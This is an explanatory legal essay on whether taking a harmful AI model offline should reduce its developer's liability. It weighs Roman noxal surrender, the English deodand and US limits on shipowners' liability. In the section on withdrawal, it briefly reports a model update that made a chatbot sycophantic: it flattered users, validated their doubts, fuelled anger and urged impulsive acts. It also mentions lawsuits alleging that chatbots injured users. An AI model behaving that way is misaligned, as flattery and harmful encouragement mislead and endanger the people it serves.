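# Should withdrawing a harmful model limit its developer's liability?

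## What withdrawing a model means and what a developer can owe

If an AI model injures people, its developer may have to compensate them and may also stop offering the model. A surrender rule would link the two by letting an owner who gives up the thing that did harm escape some or all further liability for it. Legal systems have had such rules for slaves, animals and ships, but almost nobody has proposed a full one for AI.

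If a chatbot injures several users and the company that runs it then takes it offline, should those users recover less when they sue for what they suffered while it was running? OpenAI has been near this position. It removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when Futurism counted nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on the model, although OpenAI (2026) gave low use as its reason. Taking a chatbot offline protects the people who would have used it next, but it does not pay for the treatment of anyone already hurt. Reducing the company's liability would therefore leave the plaintiffs with less money unless some other fund made up the difference.

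### Weights, versions and access

A stored model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing by comparison. A model exists wherever somebody keeps a copy, so unlike an ox or a ship, it can be in several places at once.

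A product's name does not reliably identify the model weights behind it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, all under the same name. Each involved new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's manner and conduct. Closely related models can also stay in use after one is retired. When OpenAI removed the text version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the voice and image features, which *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes as different models that use "a similar base model". A rule that gave credit for "withdrawing GPT-4o" would therefore have to specify whether that meant removing one faulty update, every version sold under the name, or everything built on the same base model.

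Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. Users send messages to those computers and receive replies. Other companies can use a hosted model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Hosting lets the developer keep control of the weights. The developer can also add filters or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

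Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it on their own machines, beyond the developer's control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

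### Four kinds of withdrawal

In a rollback, the mildest form of withdrawal, the developer replaces a model version with an earlier one and keeps the service running. In April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on a Friday and found over the weekend that it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because users keep the product, a rollback can cost a developer very little. Any fault the two versions share also remains in the service.

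A developer that ends access stops serving the model to some or all of its users. GPT-4o, for example, stayed available through the API after it left ChatGPT, and business customers could use it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026. Access can also end for everyone at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both for all customers. The order concerned national security, not injured users, but it showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Access can also return quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that the company had restored it. OpenAI had voluntarily reversed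 a withdrawal in 2025, when it brought GPT-4o back after users objected to losing it.

When a developer retires a model but keeps its weights, it intends the withdrawal to last. Developers retire models mainly because each additional model costs money to serve. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly for research and partly so that it could offer old models again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A retired model may be in the same technical state as a paused one, with its file stored and nobody serving it, so that the two differ only in what the developer intends. A court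 that wanted to reward retirement but not a pause would have to rely on the developer's promise to keep the model withdrawn, or find a way to enforce that promise.

Deleting a copy of a model's weights means nobody can run the model from that copy again. How much this achieves depends on how many other copies exist. The developer of a hosted model may hold all of them, including backups, unless someone has stolen one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it warned that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Deletion achieves very little for a downloadable model, because everyone who downloaded the file still has a working model after the developer wipes its own servers.

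### What a developer can owe

Liability means that a court holds a person or company responsible for harm to somebody else. The relevant field is tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that each US state and each EU member state largely sets its own tort law. Plaintiffs usually bring several claims in the same suit. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists the claims in the chatbot suits as strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, which relatives claim after a fatal injury.

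Negligence is liability for carelessness. According to Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff harm. Software developers have two main duties, to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. Much of the case then depends on what the developer knew and did before release. By OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its formal evaluations looked good and a small trial group of users liked it. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff would stress the testers' unease and the company would stress the evaluations.

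Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without proof of fault, even if it took all reasonable care. According to Herbosch, the plaintiff must show that the model is a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in it caused damage while it was unaltered. Purely financial loss does not count as damage. The requirement that the product be unaltered could matter a good deal for downloadable models, which users often retrain. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies such a model for harmful ends.

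In practice, a strict liability claim is often less strict than its name suggests. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint itself, and a failure to warn leaves users unaware of a risk that is not obvious. US courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. Most of them judge a design by weighing the product's risks against its usefulness, and they judge warnings by what was reasonable, so both tests are close to negligence. Claims over chatbots mostly concern design and warnings. For instance, the petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) alleges defective design, inadequate testing and failure to warn.

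It is also unclear whether a hosted chatbot is a product. Herbosch finds the case for calling it a service strongest where the developer runs the system itself and charges for the outputs, but still expects courts to treat AI agents as products. Sharkey reaches a similar result because the same mass-marketed code exposes many people to the same risk, which is the problem product liability developed to address. Courts have so far split on related technology. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court in Florida let a strict design-defect claim over a chatbot proceed in 2025. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California court declined to extend product liability to social media platforms, but the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, so a developer that defeats a product liability claim may still lose on negligence.

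A plaintiff who wins may obtain compensatory damages, punitive damages or an injunction. Compensatory damages are money to make up for losses such as medical bills, lost earnings, pain, or the support that someone who died would have given their family. Courts base the amount on those losses. They may add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, depending on how badly the defendant behaved. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It could require a developer to end access to a model, which the developer might also have done without an order.

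Negligence and strict product liability both concern events up to the moment of injury, so what the developer does with the model later is not an element of either claim. A developer that wants withdrawal to reduce liability it has already incurred would need another rule, and more than one kind exists.

### Release, cap or added sanction

Giving up an object can release its owner from the injured person's claim. In Roman law, for example, noxal surrender let an owner hand over the slave, child or animal that had done wrong instead of paying damages.

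The law can instead cap the developer's liability, so that the injured person keeps the claim but cannot collect more than a fixed amount. US law caps shipowners' liability this way, at the value of the ship after the accident.

Losing the object can also be a punishment added to the debt, in which case the owner still owes everything it owed before. The closest historical example is the deodand. Until 1846, English law required the owner of an object that had caused a death to forfeit it, usually by paying a sum of money instead.

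To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the object is worth $3 million and the owner picks the cheapest lawful option.

| Effect of giving up the object | Owner's loss if the harm is $10 million | What the injured receive | Owner's loss if the harm is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $3 million, by handing over the object | The object, worth $3 million | $1 million, by paying and keeping the object |
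| Cap at the object's value | $3 million | $3 million in money | $1 million |
| Added sanction | $13 million | $10 million in money | $4 million |

Under either a release or a cap, the owner loses the smaller of two amounts, the harm or the value of the object. Both therefore help the owner only when the harm is greater than the object's value. Under an added sanction, the owner loses the sum of the two amounts.

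For the injured, though, a release is worth only as much as what they receive in return. The comparison with AI is awkward here because an animal keeps its value when it changes hands, while a deleted model is worth nothing to anyone. If deleting the model released the developer from liability in the $10 million case, the developer would lose a $3 million asset and the injured would get nothing. If retiring the model but keeping its weights were enough, the injured would still get nothing and the developer would keep the asset.

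Arguments about whether withdrawal should count depend on which of these effects a rule would have. The objection that victims go unpaid is strong against a release, weaker against a cap, and irrelevant when a court orders both deletion and full compensation. The kind of withdrawal also matters. If a developer received a release merely for ending access, people would lose their claims permanently, but the developer could restore access the following week.

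## Noxal surrender in Roman law

Roman law released an owner from liability if he handed over the wrongdoer, but this was a stricter requirement than ending access to a model. The handover was permanent, the victim became the new owner, and an owner who could have prevented the wrong could not escape liability this way. Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a student textbook from the second century, calls the victim's claim against the father or master a noxal action and applies it to private wrongs such as theft by a son or slave. Most of the detail comes from the Digest, a sixth-century collection of excerpts from earlier jurists, which Scott (1932) translated into English as *The Digest or Pandects*.

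The rule treated people as property. A slave had no say in the transfer and afterwards belonged to someone with a grievance against them. Fathers could once surrender their children in the same way, but by the time of the emperor Justinian, lawyers considered that inhumane and confined the practice to slaves and animals.

### From the wrong to the handover

The victim sued whoever had the slave in their power when the case began. The case opened before the praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, and an owner who did not want to contest the claim could give up the slave at this stage. Otherwise the two sides joined issue, meaning that they fixed the question in dispute and sent it to a judge. According to Gaius, Roman judges of this period always made their awards in money, so a victim who won had a judgment for a definite sum, which the owner could pay or avoid by surrendering the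 slave.

An owner who lost the case could still surrender the slave instead of paying. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, explained that an owner condemned to pay ten or surrender the slave owed only the ten, but that the law let him discharge the debt by surrendering the slave. Pelloso (2023), in *Sul rapporto tra nossalità e vendetta a partire da Gai 4.75-76*, concludes that the owner could do so until the parties joined issue in a second action, which the victim brought to enforce the judgment. An owner could therefore contest the claim, learn exactly how much it would cost to keep the slave, and only then decide whether to pay.

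Surrender gave the victim ownership of the slave and ended the claim, even if the slave was worth much less than the damages. Under Justinian, a slave who later raised enough money to compensate the new owner in full could apply to the praetor for freedom. Ulpian held that if several people owned the slave, the victim could sue any one of them for the whole amount. That owner could escape liability by surrendering just a share in the slave before the parties joined issue, but only by surrendering the entire slave afterwards.

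One slave could wrong several people, but the owner could surrender him only once. In Scott's translation, Ulpian considers dividing the slave among the victims but prefers to give him entirely to the first to obtain judgment. The praetor then refused to enforce any later judgment against the former owner. If the owner paid the first victim instead, the next could still sue. Surrender was therefore most attractive to an owner whose slave had done a great deal of harm, and in those cases most of the victims got nothing. If withdrawing a chatbot released its developer from liability on the same terms, injured users would compete to obtain the first judgment.

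A parallel rule, which Ulpian traced to the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code of law, covered animals. The owner either gave up the animal or paid for the damage. Because an animal lacks reason and so cannot commit a wrong, the victim had to show only that a normally tame animal had behaved savagely, like a mule that kicked a groom at an inn and broke his leg. If a load fell because the driver was careless or had overloaded the animal, the victim instead brought an ordinary claim for wrongful damage, which the careless person could not escape by giving up the animal. A separate edict forbade people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. Anyone who broke it and caused an injury had to pay double the damage or, if the victim was a free person, a sum the judge considered fair.

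### Limits on the owner's choice

Liability followed the slave who had done the wrong, so an owner could not avoid it by selling the slave before the victim sued. Gaius explains that the victim could sue the new owner, and that a slave who had since gained freedom was personally liable. A buyer therefore took on the risk of being sued for earlier wrongs, and presumably paid less for a slave with a bad history. Waiting did not help an owner either, since Ulpian held that noxal actions did not expire while somebody still had the power to surrender the slave.

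If the defendant denied having the slave in their power, the praetor let the victim either demand an oath or bring a suit in which the defendant could not surrender the slave instead of paying. A victim who sued and proved the denial false recovered full damages. The same applied if the owner had fraudulently got rid of the slave, for example by ordering them to run away. An owner could usually withdraw a denial until the parties joined issue.

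The most important limit on surrender concerned what the owner knew. If a slave killed somebody with the owner's knowledge, Ulpian treated the owner as the killer, who owed full damages and could not surrender the slave instead. Ulpian defined knowledge narrowly, as being able to prevent the wrong and failing to do so. His contemporary Paul gave the example of an owner who watches from across a river while a slave does damage against the owner's will. That owner keeps the option to surrender the slave because he cannot stop the damage. US law applies a comparable test to shipowners who want to cap their liability.

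Unlike ordinary noxal liability, a knowing owner's liability was personal. It survived the sale, freeing or death of the slave, but did not pass to the owner's heirs. A knowing owner who had sold the slave was no longer liable once the victim sued the buyer. If two people owned a slave and only one knew of the wrong and could have stopped it, the other could surrender the slave. Paul thought it unjust for the surrender of a worthless slave to release the knowing owner too, so the victim could sue that owner for the damages minus the slave's value.

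Celsus, an earlier jurist, argued that one of the relevant statutes excused a slave who obeyed an order, because the owner would have killed a slave who disobeyed. Ulpian preferred the view that the slave was not excused even when the owner was liable.

It is unclear how the knowledge test would apply to a model that talks to millions of people. A developer rarely knows about a particular harmful conversation as it happens, but it may know that such conversations occur at some rate. The animal cases suggest that general awareness of this kind did not remove the option of surrender. Ulpian's examples include a horse with a habit of kicking, which its owner could still surrender. But when a dog broke loose and a better handler could have held it, or would not have taken it along that route, the person in charge was liable and could not surrender the dog instead. On this approach, a court would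 focus on what the developer did to control its model's failures, rather than on its knowledge that they sometimes happen.

### If the slave or animal died first

If the slave or animal died before the parties joined issue, an owner who had not known about the harmful act owed the victim nothing. According to Ulpian, if somebody killed an animal after that point, its owner could no longer surrender it and had to either pay the damages or transfer to the victim the owner's claim against the killer.

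Whether an owner could surrender a corpse is less clear. Ulpian wrote that surrendering an animal meant giving it up alive. Gaius mentions a rule against surrendering a dead man, but adds that handing over the body satisfied the judgment if the offender had died a natural death. Pelloso notes that about twenty lines just before this remark are illegible in the only manuscript of the full text. The surviving fragments of an ancient commentary on the passage also have gaps and seem to conflict with it. Historians therefore do not know how Gaius reconciled the exception with the rule.

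The disagreement matters because a corpse has no value as compensation. If handing over a corpse was enough, surrender cannot have been only a way of compensating the victim in kind. It must also have freed the owner from liability once he had given up whatever was left. Courts face much the same choice with a deleted model, which is equally worthless to the victim.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a slave worth 4,000 sesterces destroys a neighbour's goods, a judge puts the damage at 10,000, and the owner takes the cheapest lawful course.

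| What happens | Owner who could not have prevented it | Owner who knew and could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner still has the slave at judgment | Surrenders the slave and loses 4,000; the neighbour bears the other 6,000 | Pays 10,000 and keeps the slave |
| The owner sells the slave before the neighbour sues | Owes nothing; the buyer must pay 10,000 or surrender the slave | Still owes 10,000 if the neighbour sues the seller, not the buyer |
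| The slave dies before the parties join issue | Loses the slave and owes nothing; the neighbour receives nothing | Loses the slave and still owes 10,000 |

In the first case, failing to step in costs the owner an extra 6,000, the amount the neighbour would otherwise not have recovered. The owner's reason to prevent harm therefore grows with the harm, but only where the owner knows about it and can stop it. An ignorant owner never loses more than 4,000, however large the damage, so making liability depend on knowledge gives owners little reason to find out what their slaves are doing and can reward them for not looking. The Roman texts on slaves do not deal with this problem directly, because their test is whether the owner could have prevented the wrong, not whether the owner should have known about it.

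### Why the Romans allowed it

Gaius defends the rule as fair to the owner, writing that it would be unjust for a father or master to lose more than the offender's body because of a son's or slave's misdeed. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the owner had no part in the wrong. But Gaius does not explain why an equally innocent victim should bear the remaining loss when the owner benefited from the slave's work.

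Many historians think the rule grew out of private vengeance. W. W. Buckland's *The Roman Law of Slavery* argues that the victim first had a claim to the offender's body, and the owner could only bargain to buy the offender back (chapter *The Slave as Man (cont.). Non-Commercial Relations (cont.). Delicts by Slaves*, 2010). Later, the owner gained a right to pay, with surrender as the alternative. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes extended the vengeance theory to objects that cause deaths.

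Pelloso accepts that the Twelve Tables probably ordered owners to surrender a guilty slave, with no right to pay instead, but he disputes that vengeance explains the whole institution. He argues that surrender also limited penalties, compensated victims and kept order, and that by Gaius's day noxal actions served mainly to limit the liability of fathers and masters. Applying the rule to AI requires something like Pelloso's reading, because a victim's revenge on the offender can't carry over to software as a limit on liability can.

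### The peculium in AI scholarship

Legal scholars who compare AI systems with Roman slaves have mostly focused on contracts. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, start from the worry that nobody may be clearly responsible for a decision an AI system makes on its own. Rome faced a related problem when masters began to put slaves in charge of shops and ships. A slave had no legal personality, and under the older law the master took the profits of a slave's contracts without having to honour them. Suppliers and customers became reluctant to deal with slaves, and the praetors gradually gave the other party to a slave's contract six legal actions against the master.

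The best known of the six relied on the peculium, a separate fund that the slave managed but the master legally owned. A creditor could claim against the master only up to the value of this fund. Gaius adds that the master first deducted whatever the slave owed him or the household, so the creditor could receive less than the fund's apparent value. If the slave had used borrowed money for the master's benefit, the master owed that part in full. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 to one of the master's creditors and spends the rest. The master owes the lender the first 5,000 in full, and the other 5,000 only up to the value of the fund.

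The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has explored a digital peculium for AI applications. An AI system would trade with a fixed sum behind it, and people who made contracts with it could claim against that sum. Heine and Quintavalla think the idea sensible but argue that scholars have focused too much on it at the expense of the other five actions. Three of those made the master liable without a cap, for instance where the master had appointed the slave to run a business or ordered a particular deal. Heine and Quintavalla therefore suggest a mixture of rules for AI, in which an owner's liability would depend on what the owner had authorised the system to do and whether the owner had profited. They do not treat Roman law as a blueprint, and they stress that slaves, unlike AI systems, were thinking and feeling people. They mention noxal liability only in passing, as an exception to the master's early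 immunity.

A capped fund such as the peculium and noxal surrender both limit what an owner can lose, but they cover different claims. The peculium protected people who had chosen to do business with a slave and could ask beforehand how much money backed the deal. Noxal actions were for victims of theft or damage, who had made no such choice. The Digest shows the difference in a case about a son, still under his father's authority, who rented an upstairs room from which something fell. In Scott's translation, the victim could not claim against the peculium because the claim did not arise from a contract. People injured by a chatbot are more like this victim than like someone who chose to do business with a slave, even though most of them will have accepted terms of use. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that insurance could cover harms outside contract.

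The two limits also affect the owner's behaviour differently. If the slave in the earlier example had a peculium of 7,000 and owed a supplier 10,000, the supplier would get at most 7,000 and the master would keep the slave. The master's liability would be the same whether the slave went on trading or never worked again. Under a digital peculium, withdrawing a model would likewise not reduce the developer's liability. Under noxal surrender, by contrast, the owner escaped the debt only by giving up the wrongdoer. The proposals for a digital peculium therefore lend little support to a surrender rule.

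Some writing on robots discusses the Roman law of wrongs. *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, by Gless, Seelmann and colleagues, has chapters on Roman slaveholders' liability and Roman tort law alongside one on tort liability for robots. The philosopher Luciano Floridi came closer to noxal liability in 2017, when the European Parliament was considering whether sophisticated robots should have their own legal status. In a newspaper article that Pelloso quotes, Floridi argued that Roman law offered a better model because "the owner of enslaved persons is responsible for any damage". He warned that giving robots legal personality would relieve the people who should control them of their responsibilities. Floridi's summary omits the option to surrender the slave, which allowed an owner who did not know of the wrong to bear much less than the full damage. A surrender rule would partly undo the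 owner responsibility he was arguing for.

None of these writers proposes letting a developer hand over a model instead of paying damages. An argument for doing so would probably begin with Gaius's reason. A developer cannot foresee everything a model will do, so it would be unfair for one unforeseeable act to cost the developer more than the model is worth. The knowledge rule would deny this option to developers that could have stepped in. The rule for animals is a better precedent than the rule for slaves. Heine and Quintavalla point out that a master was liable only if the slave was at fault, which is difficult to establish for software, whereas the owner of a kicking mule was liable even though the mule could not be at fault.

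Unlike the Roman owner of a mule, a developer makes the thing that causes the harm. Many harmful outputs come from the way the developer trained or tested the system, which makes them more like a load falling from an overloaded mule than a mule's sudden kick. Roman law gave no option to surrender the animal when overloading had caused the damage. A surrender rule based on Roman law could therefore help a developer only against strict liability claims, not when a court had found it negligent.

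## The deodand in English law

In English law, an animal or object that had caused a death was called a deodand, and its owner forfeited it to the Crown or to a local landowner. The dead person's family got a share only if somebody chose to give it one. Before 1846 the family generally had no claim against anyone, so forfeiting a deodand did not release the owner from a debt, as surrendering a slave did for a Roman owner.

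### How a jury found a deodand

When somebody died suddenly, the coroner, a local official, called a jury to establish how. A jury that blamed an animal or a movable object could declare it a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and put a value on it. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* recounts a medieval London case in which a drunk man fell from the top of a stair and the jury valued the stair at sixpence. In many places the Crown had granted away its right to deodands, so the money went to a lord of the manor or a town corporation. Owners usually paid the value and kept the object, though historians disagree about whether they had a right to do so. Some owners never paid because nobody collected the money.

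The owner did not have to be at fault. Lord Campbell, who led the campaign for abolition, said that if a man took Campbell's sword without permission and killed somebody with it, Campbell would forfeit the sword. In his speech of February 1845, reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he also set out the distinctions lawyers had built up over the centuries. Most followed from a maxim that whatever "moved to the death" was forfeit.

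| What happens | What the owner forfeits |
|---|---|
| A man climbing a stationary wagon falls from its wheel | The wheel |
| The wagon is moving when he falls | The wagon, the horses and the load |
| A man falls from a ship in salt water | Nothing |
| A man falls from a ship in fresh water | The ship, its furniture and its cargo |
| The door of a house falls on somebody | Nothing, because the door is fixed to land |
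| A church bell falls on somebody | Nothing, because the bell is consecrated |

Juries often ignored or bent these rules. When a sailor fell from a mast in 1336, the jury found that only a rope on the ship had been moving, and charged ten shillings for it. In 1272 a workman climbed a ladder into a belfry near Bedford to look for pigeons, fell through an opening and died the next day. He had already left the ladder when he fell, but the jury still made it a deodand. The local prior also had to pay a fine for taking the ladder without authority, and Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury held him partly to blame for the death.

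### What the family could claim

In *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), an English court held that relatives could not recover damages for a death, so the owner had no liability to them for the deodand to settle. An injured person could sue, but that claim ended if the person died. In a July 1846 debate reported in Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, said that if a man died while suing a railway company over his injuries, the case stopped, and his family had to bear his medical bills and the costs of the lawsuit.

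A careless company could therefore owe more for a broken leg than for a death. Campbell joked in the Lords, according to Hansard, that a railway company would be very sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg but would not care a farthing if it killed him. The company owed no damages for a death, only any deodand imposed. Passengers who survived the same accident could still sue, and the deodand did not reduce the damages they could recover.

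Families sometimes received the deodand. In 1825 the authorities granted two London widows the deodands from their husbands' deaths, £50 for a coach and horses and £10 for a cask of ginger. After the stuntman Robert Cocking died in 1837 because his parachute failed, the Treasury gave the parachute to a fund for his widow, who never collected it. In 1833 a jury apparently persuaded a shipowner to support a dead man's widow by threatening to impose a deodand. But Kirton-Darling stresses that relatives could not compel the coroner, the jury or the Crown to give them anything.

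### Juries and the railways

Deodands were most common in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Research has found valuable ones in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, although historians used to think deodands had almost died out before the railways arrived. In the first known railway deodand, in April 1833, a jury charged £2 for one wagon and its sand after a train of three sand wagons killed a girl named Jane Hazell. By 1840 juries were setting sums of £500, £800 and £2,000.

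The historian Smith argues that juries had little choice, because the law required them to forfeit whatever had moved and a train was clearly very valuable. Kirton-Darling replies that juries could still have set a low value or singled out one part of the train, as the Hazell jury did. Some juries stated their motives. One set a deodand of £10 on a steam-carriage after a fatal accident in London, and The Spectator reported that it did so to show disapproval of such vehicles on common roads.

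The £2,000 award followed a collision near Harrow on the London and Birmingham Railway. The Spectator reported in December 1840 that a driver with a record of recklessness had run past a red light, killing himself and another man. The jury found the driver guilty of murder and set the deodand on two engines and their tenders. It also criticised the directors for keeping him on and for giving printed instructions to men who could not read. An agent of the lord of the manor attended the inquest to claim the money.

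The coroner at Harrow was Thomas Wakley, a doctor and radical MP. He later told the Commons about a £2,000 deodand on the same railway, almost certainly the Harrow one. Expecting a challenge, he got the Attorney General and another leading barrister to approve the paperwork. The Court of Queen's Bench, which reviewed inquests, still threw out the award.

The Sonning Cutting case ended the same way. Early on 24 December 1841 a Great Western goods train ran into a landslip near Reading. The company had put its third-class passengers, mostly stonemasons, in carriages between the engine and the heavy goods wagons, which crushed them. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth in hospital. The first inquest jury found the deaths accidental but set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. It blamed the company for placing the passengers so near the engine and for not watching the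 cutting closely enough. A second jury added £100 for the ninth victim. After *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each, the lord of the manor, Robert Palmer, wrote to the paper to say he might not be entitled to the money. The court quashed both awards on technical grounds, and the company never paid them, though it paid hospital bills for the injured.

Campbell claimed that the court had almost always quashed such awards for ten years. He exaggerated, since the Grand Junction Railway lost its challenge in 1839, but the legal obstacle was real. In his account, the deodand was never meant to punish the owner and did not apply to murder or manslaughter. If a jury thought somebody had been grossly negligent, it should have returned a verdict of manslaughter against that person. A company's lawyers could therefore have an award struck out more easily when the jury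 had clearly explained why the company deserved to pay.

### Why Parliament passed two Acts in August 1846

Two months after Sonning, an MP asked the government whether it would change the law to let families claim compensation. The Attorney General replied, according to Hansard, that he knew of no such plan. In 1845 Campbell argued for abolishing deodands, which he considered absurd, but only if families gained a right to sue. Until then, he thought, the threat of a forfeit might make railway directors and coach owners more careful. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, agreed the following year. He called deodands the only existing security against reckless killing and treated their abolition as a strong argument for the compensation bill.

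In April 1846, according to Hansard, Campbell complained mainly that under the existing law relatives received nothing, however negligent the killer had been, while any penalty went to the Crown or the lord of the manor. The Attorney General, Sir John Jervis, added that a deodand depended on the value of the object, not the harm it had done. The Sonning jury's £1,000 came to £125 for each of the eight deaths it considered. In Scotland, where relatives could already sue, the Lord Advocate had recently advised a railway company to settle with one bereaved family by paying the children £1,000 and the widow a further large sum.

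Parliament could have kept deodands and given the money to the victims' families. An article in the *Monthly Law Magazine* had suggested a version of this in 1841, and Jervis told the Commons in July 1846 that such a change was very desirable. By 11 August he had turned against the idea. According to Hansard, he argued that lords of the manor would demand compensation if Parliament redirected their deodands to the families, but not if it abolished them. He also doubted that a coroner's court could set the right amount.

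The MP James Stuart Wortley opposed abolishing deodands because they gave the poor a cheap and ready form of compensation. He feared that the new right to sue would apply only against the employee who had caused the death, who usually had no money. Wortley wanted a committee to study the question further but lost the vote by 51 to 6, and both bills passed that day.

The UK Parliament's *Deodands abolition (1846)* received royal assent on 18 August and ended deodands from 1 September. Parliament called the old law "unreasonable and inconvenient" in the preamble. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* followed on 26 August. It made anyone who would have been liable to an injured person if they had lived liable for their death, for the benefit of the victim's wife, husband, parents and children. Campbell expected damages to deter as well as compensate. According to Hansard, he predicted that juries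 would award enough to teach careless railway companies "a proper lesson".

In practice many families still received little. They had to prove negligence, and the courts compensated only financial loss. Judges treated workers as having accepted the risks of their jobs, and poor families struggled to afford a lawsuit. Wortley's worry about cost was reasonable, since a coroner's jury had needed no proof of fault and had sat within days of the death. But the forfeits he defended had rarely reached the families either.

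The deodand is a poor precedent for reducing the liability of a developer that gives up a model. Parliament replaced the deodand with damages based on the bereaved family's loss, and did not treat the loss of the object as a substitute for compensation. Like a deodand, a court order to delete a model takes something from the developer without paying anyone who was hurt.

### Was the object guilty?

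Surrender would seem more natural under Oliver Wendell Holmes's theory in *The Common Law* (1881) that early law directed revenge at the thing that had done the harm, whether a slave, an ox or a cart. Holmes thought an owner was liable because of "his ownership of the offending thing and his failure to surrender it". On this theory, giving up the object would originally have settled the matter, because the owner had done nothing else wrong. In England the king later took over the family's claim to the object, and the Church took over the king's. *Governing “Things”* (Wilson, 2024), an article about AI, repeats the idea of the guilty object and discusses deodands alongside animal trials and the forced deletion of algorithms.

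Jacob Finkelstein, a historian of ancient Mesopotamia, disputed Holmes's history in *The Goring Ox* (1973). The oldest surviving laws on oxen that kill people make a negligent owner pay and impose no penalty on the ox, so punishing things cannot simply be a relic of the earliest law. Finkelstein linked the deodand to a later Western idea of sovereignty, under which a violent death concerned the ruler as well as the family.

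In a 2005 study of deodands, Anna Pervukhin argues that juries made the law case by case and that legal writers later invented many of the rules to explain the juries' decisions. One such rule exempted deaths of children under 14 where the object had not been moving. Pervukhin thinks it arose because most deaths of young children happened at home and juries did not want to punish grieving parents. If so, the rule was not based on the object's guilt.

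Kirton-Darling adds that the jury was there to explain a death, not to try the object, and could explain the death without naming a deodand. The historian Geoffrey MacCormack doubts that juries thought they were declaring objects evil, but he also thinks the evidence cannot settle where the practice came from, so Holmes may be right about its distant origins. His theory does not explain why a jury would charge for a rope but not the ship, or why the Sonning jury criticised the company's safety precautions, because those juries were deciding how much an owner should pay.

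The United States did not adopt the deodand, and the constitutions of New Hampshire and Vermont forbid it. But American governments can bring civil forfeiture cases against property used in a crime, even if its owner is innocent. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed Puerto Rico to keep a leased yacht on which the authorities had found marijuana, although the leasing company knew nothing about the drugs. Justice William Brennan's opinion for the Court discussed the deodand but traced American forfeiture more directly to English customs and revenue statutes. He suggested that the Constitution might protect an owner who did not know of the crime and had done everything reasonable to prevent it. Such a defense resembles the Roman knowledge rule, but it would have let the company keep its yacht rather than reduce a debt to a victim.

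## Shipowners who limit liability to the value of the ship

Under the US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which is still in force, a shipowner who had no part in the fault behind an accident owes at most what the ship is worth afterwards, plus its earnings from the voyage. The owner can pay that sum in money or hand over the ship itself. Medieval maritime law already limited shipowners' liability, and Holmes suggested in *The Common Law* that this limit might rest on the same ground as noxal surrender in Roman law.

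Under ordinary English and American law, the owner of a ship that negligently hit another owed the whole loss, as in any other negligence case, according to *The Main v. Williams*, a US Supreme Court decision of 1894. The British Parliament made an exception in 1734 for owners who lacked "privity or knowledge" of the wrong, and Congress later adopted the phrase in its own Act. According to an 1850 House report quoted in *The Infamous “Titanic” Law and the Key Bridge Collapse* (Patel, 2025), the American Act was meant to increase the number of American ships in world trade.

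### How an owner claims the cap

To limit its liability, the owner must start a case in federal court within six months of receiving a written claim. The current text of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Exoneration and Limitation of Liability* (2023), lets the owner deposit money or security equal to the value of the ship and its "pending freight", meaning the earnings from the voyage. The owner can instead transfer its interest in both to a trustee who acts for the claimants. Every other lawsuit over the accident then stops, and the claimants must pursue their losses in the owner's case.

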